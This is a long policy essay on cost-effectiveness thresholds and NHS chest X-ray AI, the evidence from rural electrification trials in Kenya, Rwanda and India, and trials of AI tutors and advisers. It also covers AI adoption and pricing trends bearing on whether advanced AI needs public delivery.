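The NHS has a fixed budget each year, so money spent on a new drug is taken from other care. A threshold is supposed to reflect the health that this other care would have produced. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, point out that NICE's early advisers set the original range by judgement, since nobody had measured the health lost elsewhere. Economists have since estimated that the NHS produces an extra QALY for about £13,000. On that estimate, when the NHS buys the £12,000 drug, one patient gains half a QALY and other patients lose almost a whole one.

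| Cost of a QALY from the care displaced | QALYs lost elsewhere when £12,000 goes to the drug | Net effect of a drug that adds 0.5 QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | 0.92 | −0.42 |
| £15,000 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| £24,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
| £35,000 | 0.34 | +0.16 |

LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS new medicine spending* reports that Huseyin Naci and colleagues applied this reasoning to the drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They estimated that these drugs cost £75 billion and produced 3.75 million QALYs, an average of £20,000 each. The same money could have produced 5 million QALYs if spent on existing services, at the £15,000 per QALY they took as typical. Unlike the patients who gained from the drugs, the people who lost out because a clinic had fewer nurses cannot be identified.

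The latest increase was part of a trade deal and also had little to do with health. The United States agreed to charge no tariffs on British medicines for three years. Britain promised to double its spending on new medicines as a share of national income, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent by 2036, and to cut the rebate that drug companies pay to the NHS. Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026), in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, put the extra cost to the English NHS at £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and estimate that it will lead to about 229,000 additional deaths. That estimate covers the whole deal, including the spending targets, and assumes the NHS gets no extra money to pay for it. If the Treasury raised the health budget to match, taxpayers would bear the cost and other services could continue.

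Drug companies and some economists dispute the low estimates. A 2026 conference poster, *Beyond the Margin*, argues that the average cost of a QALY could be a better guide than the cost of an additional QALY, because the NHS may not cut its least valuable services first. The poster suggests that the average may be above the new range, a calculation that depends on assuming that health care produced 40 to 60 percent of the rise in life expectancy since 1948. The lower estimates don't need that assumption. Researchers derived them from how deaths changed as NHS spending changed, so they already reflect the cuts managers actually make, good or bad. They are weaker on quality of life, because researchers had to infer much of that effect from the effect on deaths.

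In *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics*, the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, accepts that opportunity costs are real but says that critics overlook the wider economy, since higher prices might persuade companies to invest in Britain or develop more drugs. Cross and colleagues reply that Britain is too small a part of the world market for its prices to have much influence on research. NICE argues on constitutional grounds that elected ministers should settle spending in a taxpayer-funded service. Ministers do have that right, but it does not change the health estimates. If the aim is to get the most health from the NHS budget, the evidence favours a lower threshold, so the case for raising it has to rest on exports and investment.

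### Queues and the inverse care law

A service that is free at the point of use can't discourage demand with prices, so people wait. The NHS in England is supposed to start planned hospital treatment within 18 weeks for 92 percent of patients, a standard it last met in early 2016. The waiting list peaked at about 7.7 million cases in 2023. A queue is fairer than a price in that poor patients can join it on the same terms as rich ones. But people with enough money can pay for private treatment instead, and some of those who keep waiting get sicker.

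Free care may also be hardest to find where people are most often ill, because a legal right to see a doctor does not make doctors want to live there. Julian Tudor Hart, a family doctor in a Welsh mining village, called this "the inverse care law" in a 1971 article of that name. He observed that doctors in poor industrial areas had more patients, sicker patients and less support from hospitals than doctors in prosperous ones. He thought the pattern was worst where health care was most exposed to the market, and that the NHS had weakened it without removing it.

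Governments can reduce the imbalance by changing where they spend money. In the 1970s, England began to adjust its regional health budgets for local need. Thailand made a similar change in one step with its payment per person, and the disappearance of the infant mortality gap suggests that this helped.

The duty to fund NICE's recommendations long applied mainly to medicines, while hospitals decided whether to buy most devices and software. NICE concedes that the NHS often doesn't use the newest devices, or offers them only in some parts of the country. In response, the government and NICE have created the National Healthtech Access Programme, which puts a few high-impact technologies through the same appraisal as medicines, with a similar guarantee of funding. One of its first two topics, announced in February 2026, is AI that helps pathologists find prostate and breast cancer in tissue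 samples.

### Installing AI for chest scans

The largest NHS programme for diagnostic AI so far did not go through that process. In June 2023 the government announced £21 million for software that analyses chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. The money went to 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, at an average of about £320,000 each. Three months later, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) advised the NHS not to use such software to guide clinical decisions for patients referred by family doctors until there was more evidence. NICE had found no relevant evidence for 10 of the 14 products it considered.

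For *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed the programme through 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents. Trusts had joined regional networks to choose the software together. The plan was to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. The three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed contracts in March, May and September 2024. The first hospitals in the programme began clinical use in May 2024. By November, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools, and 43 were by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

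Much of the delay came before installation. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some of the staff judging them doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the products apart. Losing companies asked for explanations, alleged bias and in some cases brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their member trusts. Some networks chose one trust to sign first and had the others agree to adopt its contract. In other networks, each trust did its own paperwork.

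Hospitals then had to connect the software to their own systems for storing and reporting scans. These systems differed between trusts, so engineers often had to repeat the work. Each trust also had its own forms for approving patient safety and data protection, and some committees met rarely. The software was centrally funded, but nobody had the power to make all 66 organisations use the same form. Clinicians handled all this alongside their normal work during a busy winter. Ramsay and colleagues found that the process went faster where a trust had a dedicated project manager, and one network that had already standardised its computer systems avoided much of the duplication.

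### Faster reports and the same wait for a diagnosis

The software moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, and a radiologist or radiographer still makes the diagnosis. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports the evaluators' later results, which were mixed. Where they could measure it, the software prioritised about 90 percent of the images that staff found highly suspicious for cancer. But the number of patients sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, for reasons the evaluators could not establish. Staff generally liked having the tools as a second pair of eyes. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

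The evaluators judged the software cost-effective because total costs were slightly lower than before and health was slightly better. But they called the gain in QALYs negligible, so small errors in the costs could change the verdict. If a tool added one-thousandth of a QALY per patient, for example, NICE's £25,000 per QALY would justify spending only £25 on each patient. Hospitals had recorded some installation costs poorly or not at all, and a modest amount of unrecorded staff time could cost that much.

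A randomised trial in five English trusts tested prioritisation more rigorously. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it, reports that the software analysed 93,326 chest X-rays. When the software set the order, the typical X-ray report took 34 hours instead of 47. The 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The 13 hours saved on reporting were only about 1 percent of the 46-day wait, and most of the rest went on further scans, clinic appointments and meetings between specialists. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays requested by family doctors.

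The software may be more useful for catching what people miss. In 53 of the cancer cases, it had flagged an X-ray that the radiologist had reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had flagged a problem. Acting on the software's warnings might have shortened some of those waits, but would also have meant more CT scans for healthy people. The choice of product would matter too. According to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*, a British comparison of commercial tools found that they often flagged different patients, and that some caught more tumours than radiologists did but also raised many more false alarms.

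In June 2026, three months after the trial results came out, the government promised £20 million to put chest X-ray AI in every English trust by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* says that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously." This comparison doesn't measure how much time the software saved, because the first figure is an average for all cases and the second covers only the most complex. Ministers have referred chest X-ray AI to the new access programme, subject to further evidence, so the national rollout may be well under way before NICE decides whether the tools are worth buying. If only hospitals using the software can produce the evidence NICE wants, that would justify a staged rollout, with some trusts starting later so that researchers could compare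 them.

### Conditions for a tax-funded right

Poor people in Thailand had a right to free care before 2001, but many began to receive more of it only when hospitals got enough money to treat them. An entitlement needs funding for whoever provides the service, and the funding has to reach places where people are sick as well as places where doctors prefer to work. The entitlement also needs spare capacity at every stage, because a faster X-ray report helps little if the patient then waits weeks for a CT scan.

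The test for new technologies depends on NICE being able to refuse them. A company will cut its price for a buyer that covers the whole country and might refuse, but it has less reason to if ministers can raise the threshold in a trade negotiation. Refusal is politically hard because the patients who want a drug can campaign for it, while those who would lose other care don't know to campaign against it.

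A drug also suits this kind of test better than software does, because it works in much the same way from place to place and a pharmacist can supply it without rebuilding a computer system. Chest-scan software has to fit each hospital's equipment and staffing, so one appraisal can't settle its value for the whole country. Hospitals need to keep measuring what it does, but many were unable to. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, found that only 8 of the 11 networks had supplied figures from before installation, although the programme had made its funding conditional on them.

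## Access, use and benefit: why a connection can change little

English hospitals that used AI to reorder chest X-rays got reports faster, but their cancer patients waited about as long for a diagnosis. Similarly, people have sometimes received electricity or AI tutors, and some have used them, without any measurable improvement in their lives. Elsewhere the same technologies seem to have raised employment, spending or test scores. Some of the best evidence on why the results differ comes from rural Kenya, where researchers set the price of an electricity connection at random.

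### Random prices in Kenya

The experiment by Lee, Miguel and Wolfram covered 150 communities in Busia and Siaya, two counties in western Kenya, each made up of the homes within 600 metres of a transformer. Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority had been extending the grid mainly to reach schools, clinics and market centres, and about 95 percent of the homes around these transformers had no connection. These families lived close to the grid, but few had access in the sense of being able to afford a connection.

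Lee and colleagues picked 2,289 unconnected households, about 15 in each community. Half the communities kept the standard price of $398. In the other half, households received a letter from the Authority offering a lower price for eight weeks. A lottery assigned each of these communities one of three prices. Households with an offer could also get a free wiring board with a light socket and two power outlets, so that the cost of wiring would not deter them.

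| Price of a connection | Communities | Households | Share that connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $398 (standard) | 75 | 1,150 | 1.3% |
| $284 | 25 | 380 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 25 | 379 | 23.7% |
| Free | 25 | 380 | About 95% |

Cutting the price by 57 percent, to $171, raised take-up by less than 25 percentage points. The energy ministry had predicted much higher demand at that price and used its forecast to justify charging $171 in a national programme.

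These choices also show how much households valued a connection. In an average community of about 85 unconnected households, the most they would pay totals $12,421, or $147 each. Connecting all of them would cost $62,618, or $739 each. Households thus valued the connections at about a fifth of the construction cost, and a programme that connected everyone would make a net loss of $593 per household. Connecting only some homes would cost less in total but more per home. Lee and colleagues' cost estimates imply about $1,470 each for five connections in a community and $1,060 each for twenty.

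The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate of how much the keenest households valued power, because the experiment tested no price above $398. Lee and colleagues tried several assumptions about this. Under the most generous, in which some households would pay up to $3,000, the programme would still lose about $465 per household.

Newly connected families used very little electricity. By the second survey they averaged about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly what a 60-watt bulb uses when lit for six hours a day. Some bought a television or an iron, and spending on kerosene fell by about $1 a month. Lee and colleagues calculated that a connection used this lightly was worth between $98 and $293 over its life. It would be worth at least $1,857 if families used 190 kilowatt-hours a month, the average in Nairobi.

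Surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection found no detectable effect on families' assets, consumption or health, or on children's test scores. People in connected homes worked somewhat longer hours and reported more satisfaction with their lives, but only the increase in satisfaction remained statistically significant after Lee and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. That increase may reflect a comfort from electric light that the other measures miss, or people may have wanted to please the interviewers. The null results are fairly precise. The average gain across the economic outcomes was 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error that rules out gains much above 0.14.

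### Credit, delays, outages and missing poles

Eight weeks is a short time to raise $171. Before the offers went out, Lee and colleagues asked households whether they would buy a connection at various prices. At $171, 58 percent said yes, but only 27 percent said they would buy if they had to pay within six weeks, which is close to the 24 percent who actually bought. Many families evidently wanted power but could not find the money in time. Taken at face value, the answers without a deadline imply that a connection was worth about $447 to each household, three times the experiment's estimate but still well short of $739. When the question offered payment by instalments, the value rose to $744. But the answers barely changed with the plan's total cost, so respondents had probably not thought hard about whether they could pay.

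Both poverty and a lack of credit limited demand. Among households that paid one of the reduced prices, 29 percent said they had gone without basic goods to do so, and 19 percent had not paid school fees. Home solar systems were widely available on credit, yet only 14 percent of households in the comparison group owned one by the end of the study. Lack of credit for the connection also cannot explain why households that got one free gained so little, though a shortage of money may have kept them from buying appliances.

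The service was also poor. Households waited an average of 188 days for power after submitting their paperwork. Over 14 months, 29 of the 150 transformers had a long blackout. These blackouts lasted four months on average, and one lasted a year. Lee and colleagues found no clear sign that recent blackouts reduced demand, but a family that expects to lose power for months has little reason to buy a refrigerator.

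Corruption and waste raised the cost. Contractors billed almost exactly what the Authority had budgeted, but the researchers had the poles counted and found 21 percent fewer than the plans listed. On a few projects, invoiced travel costs were also about a third higher than the distances justified. Even if construction costs were cut by a fifth, a connection would still cost about $590.

Lee and colleagues then estimated what would happen if incomes grew by 3 percent a year for 30 years, households could borrow, the transformers kept working, connections came promptly and contractors stopped padding their bills. Together, these improvements would turn the programme's loss of $593 per household into a gain of $83, but no single one was enough to produce a gain. The calculation leaves out the cost of the transformers, typically about $22,000 each, and any benefit from powering schools and clinics.

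Averages may also hide households that benefited. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, compared households that would pay for a connection with those that would take one only if it was free. A connection led the paying group to own 83 percent more types of appliance, and its members seemed more likely to find work or run a business. The other group bought no more appliances than before. Most of these differences are uncertain because few households paid. The paying households were already better off, and 32 percent had a bank account, compared with 15 percent of the others. But an index of education, income and similar traits did not predict who gained, so ambition or opportunity may matter too.

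Governments therefore face an awkward choice. Charging for connections directs them to people who can use them, but excludes any who cannot raise the money. Giving connections away reaches everyone, including many who can afford to power only a bulb. Lee and colleagues propose combining connections with help in obtaining appliances, or starting in places that already have roads, markets and growing incomes.

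### Ten years later in Rwanda

Thirty-two months may be too soon to judge, since American factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. A longer study comes from Rwanda, which raised the share of households with electricity from 6 percent in 2009 to 54 percent in 2023, one of the fastest increases in Africa. For *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues returned in 2022 to 41 rural communities that had been on the grid for an average of eight to nine years. They interviewed 820 households near the lines and checked the results against the electricity purchases of 147,000 rural customers.

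Near the lines, 82 percent of households had a connection, hardly more than in 2015. Across whole communities, including homes farther away, 51 percent did. The typical connected household used 4 kilowatt-hours a month, even less than in Kenya, and electricity purchases tended to fall after the first years. Only 23 percent owned any appliance other than a lamp, phone or radio, and 4.5 percent used an appliance to earn money.

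Rwanda also lacked some of Kenya's problems. Blackouts were infrequent, and a household near the line could connect for $93. Cheaper power would probably not have changed much. According to research that Masselus and colleagues cite, cutting the price per unit by almost half raised consumption by just over 10 percent among the smallest users.

The study had no comparison group without electricity, so it cannot measure the effect on incomes directly. But a household that uses 4 kilowatt-hours a month is unlikely to have transformed its livelihood. Masselus and colleagues conclude that rural grids in the region are hard to justify by their economic returns and that fairness, or a right to electricity, is a stronger argument. A government that accepts such a right still has to choose how to fulfil it, and home solar equipment could supply, at much lower cost, most of the electricity these families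 now use.

### Large and small villages in India

In India, the results of electrification differed with village size. A national programme that began in 2005 set out to bring electricity to more than 100,000 villages and improve the supply in over 300,000 others. It also gave free connections to households below the poverty line. In its first phase, a village qualified only if it contained a neighbourhood of more than 300 people. Villages just above and just below this cutoff should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the programme.

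Burlig and Preonas (2022), in *Out of the darkness and into the light?*, made this comparison in a sample of more than 10,000 villages. Eligible villages were more likely to have power for shops and businesses and were brighter at night in satellite images. But spending per person did not rise by more than 2 percent, and they found no clear change in jobs, firms or school enrolment. About 91 percent of villages just below the cutoff already had some power for homes, so the comparison mainly tests the value of a better supply for businesses, not of first access to power at home.

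To study larger villages, Burlig and Preonas compared districts funded between 2005 and 2008 with districts funded later. In the first group, the programme had connected only about one in seven of the households without power, so the researchers scaled up its effects to estimate what full electrification would do. They estimated a yearly return over 20 years of zero for a village of 300 people, 13 percent for one of 1,000 and 33 percent for one of 2,000. A common test for public projects is a return of 10 to 12 percent.

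Larger villages gained partly because each connection cost less and partly because people there benefited more. In villages of about 2,000 people, full electrification doubled spending per person, an increase of about $17 a month, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Expanding Electricity Access Doesn't Always Increase Wealth, Study Finds* (2024). The number of firms grew by 10 percent and the number of people they employed by 9 percent, but there was no such growth in small villages. A plausible explanation is that a shop needs enough customers to cover the cost of a refrigerator.

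The size of the returns is less certain than the overall pattern. Scaling up estimates from a partial programme also scales up their errors, and for the larger villages the margin of error was wide enough to include a tripling of spending. The comparison between districts also relies on stronger assumptions than the comparison at the cutoff, because districts that applied early may have differed from those that applied late.

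### South Africa and Brazil: large gains in doubt

The best-known evidence for large gains comes from South Africa. After apartheid ended, the state utility, Eskom, connected homes free of charge in areas that previous governments had neglected. Dinkelman (2010), in *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, studied rural communities in the province of KwaZulu-Natal between 1996 and 2001. Communities that got power early may have already been growing or had political influence, so Dinkelman used the slope of the land to isolate the effect of electricity. Power lines cost more to build on steep land, which gave Eskom a reason to start with flatter places. If slope affects employment only through electricity, comparing flat and steep communities shows the effect of power.

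Using this method, Dinkelman estimates that electrification raised women's employment by 9.5 percentage points within five years, from a starting level of about 7 percent. Dinkelman's main explanation is that electricity saved time at home. Almost 80 percent of households had cooked with wood, and the people who collected it, mostly women, spent about two working days a week doing so. Electricity may also have let women earn money at home by cutting hair, charging phones or preparing food, although Dinkelman had no data on such businesses.

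Bensch, Gotz and Ankel-Peters (2020) rechecked the result in *Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* and found that slope also predicted employment in places that had not received electricity. Slope affected where roads were built too, so roads may have created some of the jobs attributed to electricity. Slope only weakly predicted which communities got power, which makes the size of the estimate unreliable. Electricity may still have helped women find work, but the 9.5-point estimate is too uncertain to use in planning a programme.

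*Development Effects of Electrification* (Lipscomb, Mobarak and Barham, 2013) simulates how Brazil's grid would have spread between 1960 and 2000 if planners had considered only the cost of building over the terrain. The researchers used this simulated grid to separate the effects of electricity from the tendency to build power lines where growth was already likely. They found large gains, apparently because workers became more productive across many industries and regions. But *Comment on "Development Effects of Electrification"* (Ankel-Peters, Bensch and Vance, 2026) reports that the estimates change when the simulation is run again. With coding errors removed, the main effects were not statistically significant in most runs, even with corrections the original researchers had proposed.

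### How the results can fit together

The claim that electricity transformed Brazil and South Africa is no longer secure, so we can't rely on a contrast between those countries and Kenya to reconcile all these studies. The remaining evidence varies widely, from no visible gain in Kenyan homes to high returns in large Indian villages and on American farms, but these results need not conflict.

Income is one likely reason. When the American rural programme began in 1935, national income per person was about $9,600 in 2017 dollars, roughly eight times the level in Kenya or India when their programmes started. American farmers could also buy appliances with government-backed credit. Many American families could therefore use their connection to pump water and run a washing machine, while most Kenyan families used theirs for a light and a phone charger.

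The surrounding economy matters too. Lee and colleagues cite research on Indian villages that grew guar, a bean whose price rose sharply in these years. Electrification increased non-farm work more in these villages than in others, perhaps because people there had money to spend and guar to process. But the Tennessee Valley Authority's benefits were about the same in farming counties as in those with factories, so local industry is not always required.

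Studies also differ in what they measure. A trial that connects some homes in a village can show the effect of a home connection, but not the effect of a new factory in the nearest town or of a power station that makes such a factory possible. Studies of whole regions can include those effects, but they also include the effects of roads, schools and anything else that arrived at the same time. The Kenyan results are therefore strong evidence against expecting home connections alone to raise poor families' incomes within three years, but weak evidence about the effects of electrifying an economy.

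### Who gained from broadband

In Norway, faster internet helped some workers and harmed others. A public programme with limited funds brought broadband to some municipalities years before others, and Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) used this difference in timing to study broadband's effects in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*. As firms adopted broadband, the wages and productivity of skilled workers rose, while less skilled workers did worse. This is probably because broadband made work that requires judgement, such as analysis and management, easier and took over some routine tasks. The rise in average productivity therefore hid losses for part of the workforce.

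In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Hjort and Poulsen found broader gains. They compared places near the main land cables with places farther away, before and after undersea cables reached the coast. Employment rose by 3 to 13 percent in three datasets covering 12 countries, and workers with little schooling also benefited. But in a 2024 comment on the paper, David Roodman attributed much of the result to errors in the recorded locations and a doubtful definition of which places the faster service reached, so the African gains are less certain than the Norwegian ones.

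Discounts can also help people who already live near a network. In *Wired and Hired* (2021), George Zuo studied a $10-a-month internet plan that the cable company Comcast introduced in 2011 for poor families with school-age children, as part of its commitments to regulators reviewing its purchase of NBCUniversal. Zuo compared eligible people with ineligible ones, inside and outside Comcast's territory, before and after the plan began. Where the plan was available, eligible people used the internet more, and their employment and earnings rose. Comcast, a private company, provided this service without a new public network. Its customers also lived in a country where employers routinely advertised jobs online, and people in a newly connected village might not have that advantage.

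### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

An early trial of AI advice found gains and losses that cancelled out. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave some an AI adviser on WhatsApp that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the rest a standard business guide.

The adviser had no effect on average business performance over five months. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start improved by about 15 percent, while those who were struggling did about 8 percent worse. Both groups asked for advice, but Otis and colleagues suggested, based on the message logs, that the struggling owners asked about harder problems. A profitable shopkeeper may need one good idea and have the money to try it, while a failing one may need to work out which of several plausible suggestions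 would make things worse.

Models have improved greatly since then, so a current adviser might avoid some of the damage. Some owners would still be unable to describe their problem fully or afford the remedy. The trial also shows that judging a programme by its average can be misleading, because an average effect of zero could mean that nobody used the adviser or that it helped half its users and hurt the rest.

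### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials published in 2026 gave students AI tutors and reached very different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led students in using a tutor based on Google's Gemini model for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress there and enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and weaker students. Google had an interest in the outcome, so an independent repeat would be useful.

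Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. *One Click Away* reports small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so the trial mostly shows what schools can expect if they only make one available, rather than how much students could learn from regular sessions.

The third trial involved 30 instructors at an American university. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, though the fall in grades does not establish this. The result is still a reason not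 to treat logins as a measure of learning, because students can use a tutor often even when it harms their learning.

The three trials differ in age group, country, product and subject, so they cannot isolate the role of the teacher. But the contrast between Sierra Leone and Tennessee fits what happened in other programmes where somebody had the job of getting people to use the service. American farmers got demonstrations and wiring loans along with their power lines, and parents in Udaipur brought more children back for vaccination when a reliable camp also gave them lentils.

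### From use to benefit

People often have to buy something else before a technology can raise their income. In the Rwandan communities, most small firms had a connection, but only 9 percent of tailors had an electric sewing machine and 31 percent of carpenters had an electric woodworking tool. By contrast, 93 percent of hairdressers had electric razors, which are much cheaper than workshop machines. About 29 percent of the communities had a welder who relied on electricity and would otherwise have needed a costly generator. Loans for equipment might therefore help some of these businesses more than further connection subsidies, but they are unlikely to help a tailor with too few customers to keep an electric machine in regular use.

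Reliability and use depend on each other. Meeks and Mahadevan (2025), in *Electricity Infrastructure*, describe a loop in which poor service discourages people from buying appliances, and low consumption leaves the utility without enough revenue to maintain the network. Better service can reverse this loop, but a steady supply is not enough where families have little money to spend on power, as in Rwanda. Governments that judge a utility by the number of new connections may make matters worse, since each lightly used line adds to its maintenance costs and brings in almost no revenue.

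Delivering a service through equipment that people already own avoids the second purchase. In the Kenyan experiment, about 85 percent of households in the comparison group had a mobile phone, although few had electricity at home. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* proposes offering AI by ordinary voice call, which requires no internet connection or smartphone. A basic phone in Kenya can cost as little as $8, and three hours of calls less than $1.

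The idea of using AI to tutor children by phone builds on a trial in Botswana during the Covid-19 school closures. Teachers texted families a few arithmetic problems each week and phoned for 15 to 20 minutes to work through them, which came to about three hours of teaching over eight weeks. Children learned substantially more at low cost. An AI tutor could make many more such calls than a school system has teachers for, but it would have to speak languages that some models handle poorly. The Center for Global Development also warns that children may have kept working partly because they felt accountable to a teacher. A trial that assigned some families a human caller and others an AI one could measure how much of the benefit depends on that.

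## How far advanced AI resembles the earlier technologies

The case for public delivery of advanced AI rests on four premises: AI brings large benefits across most of life, markets alone will leave many people without it or with a much worse version, public delivery can remove the cause of that gap, and doing so is worth more than it costs. Electricity for American farms probably met all four conditions, but household connections in rural Kenya cost far more than families thought they were worth. The price of AI is falling much faster than in either of those cases, so some of the people the market leaves out this year may not need help next year.

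### Benefits, with or without an account

Some uses of AI have clearly helped poor people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government used software designed for targeting online advertising to identify the country's poorest residents from satellite images and mobile phone records, then sent them cash by phone. *Technology for Development* (Bjorkegren and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that this helped the money reach the people with the greatest need, though only after researchers had interviewed tens of thousands of recipients to fit the system to local ideas of poverty. The recipients didn't need to use AI themselves, so a government can spread some of the benefits of AI without giving people accounts to use it.

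Many people doubt that AI's benefits will outweigh its harm. In a Pew survey reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), only 16 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for society. The trials of AI tutors and AI business advice produced losses as well as gains.

Yet Americans are using AI more. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* describes polling in which 19 percent used it at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8 percent in March. People rarely use a product almost daily if they get nothing from it, but frequent use shows only what they think they gain, not any harm to others. The evidence for large benefits is stronger for particular uses, such as teacher-led tutoring, than for AI in general.

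### Who uses AI

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软报告* (2026). The share was 64.3 percent in Singapore and 33.0 percent in the United States. South Africa had reached 23.1 percent a quarter earlier, the highest share Microsoft measured in Africa (Davison, *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind*, 2026). The table combines the latest figures with those in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). "Global North" broadly means the world's richer countries.

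| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's share divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the share of people using AI grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. The estimates are also rough. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft starts from anonymous data from its own products, then adjusts for other devices and for phones. The phone adjustment matters most in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

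AI use also varies within rich countries. In a US Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 40.2 percent of people in households with incomes under $25,000 said that someone at home had used AI in the past two months, compared with 76.7 percent at $150,000 or more. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports 29.6 percent for people who had not finished high school. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) finds that similar shares of men and women now use chatbots, but men use them more often.

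Few people pay for AI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9 percent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Consumers with incomes above $200,000 were 70 percent more likely to pay than those with incomes below $50,000, and people under 55 were 80 percent more likely than older people. In Britain, about one adult in 20 pays, and people under 30 are five times as likely to do so as people over 60, according to the University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge*. The income gap in Britain is shrinking, as early subscribers earned 70 percent more than the average worker and recent ones earn 30 percent more.

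Most Americans don't subscribe to an AI service, and price does not seem to be the reason. The usual plan costs $20 a month, and about 2 percent of households pay for one, while roughly 25 percent pay for streaming, according to bank data in Illingworth (2026), *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*. Many of the households that pay for streaming could presumably afford AI but either don't want it or find the free version good enough.

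### Free services, falling prices and mobile phones

Private companies have spread AI very quickly without a public programme. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools in less than three years, a faster start than that of the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone. So few people pay for AI that most of these users must have relied on free services or on accounts from an employer or school.

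Prices are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of standard tests falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could correctly answer 75 percent of the questions on a PhD-level science exam at an average cost of $300 per thousand questions. Just under 18 months later, a newer model did equally well for 40 cents per thousand.

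*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the estimate on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Real work may not get cheaper as fast, because somebody often has to check the result. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article objected that some of the fall in price may reflect companies selling at a loss. If investors stopped covering those losses, companies could offer less for free.

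Competition should push AI companies to pass most of the savings on to users. Egan and colleagues found that these companies keep only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers from one year to the next, and that people switch more often around major releases. They estimate that customers will get a large share of the value these services create, unless one company's models become much better than the rest.

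Mobile phones are the best precedent for leaving delivery to private firms. Most families in the Kenyan electricity experiment had a phone but no power at home. A phone mast serves everyone within range without a wire to each house, so connecting a home costs far less than for electricity. Prepaid credit lets poor customers buy a few minutes at a time, and competition between operators helped bring down prices. Governments licensed the operators and divided up the radio spectrum, and in some countries the state owned the main network. But private companies built most of the world's mobile networks and expected customers to cover the cost.

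That success has limits. Jochai Ben-Avie, who co-founded a fund that finances community networks, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Let AI Become the Newest Digital Divide* that large telecoms companies have had more than three decades to connect everyone and have failed because doing so does not suit their business models. The article put the number of people offline at 2.7 billion. The UN now estimates that 76 percent of people use the internet, which leaves closer to 2 billion offline, so the market and existing programmes are still making progress. Most people still offline live within reach of a mobile signal, so a new mast would not help them.

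### From having AI to having good AI

A person with a free chatbot may have much worse AI than someone who pays. Free accounts usually limit use of the strongest released models, and AI companies have stronger models they have not released. Falling prices do not remove this difference, because the 13-fold fall is in the cost of a fixed level of ability. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running the best models of the day on standard tests has stayed flat or risen.

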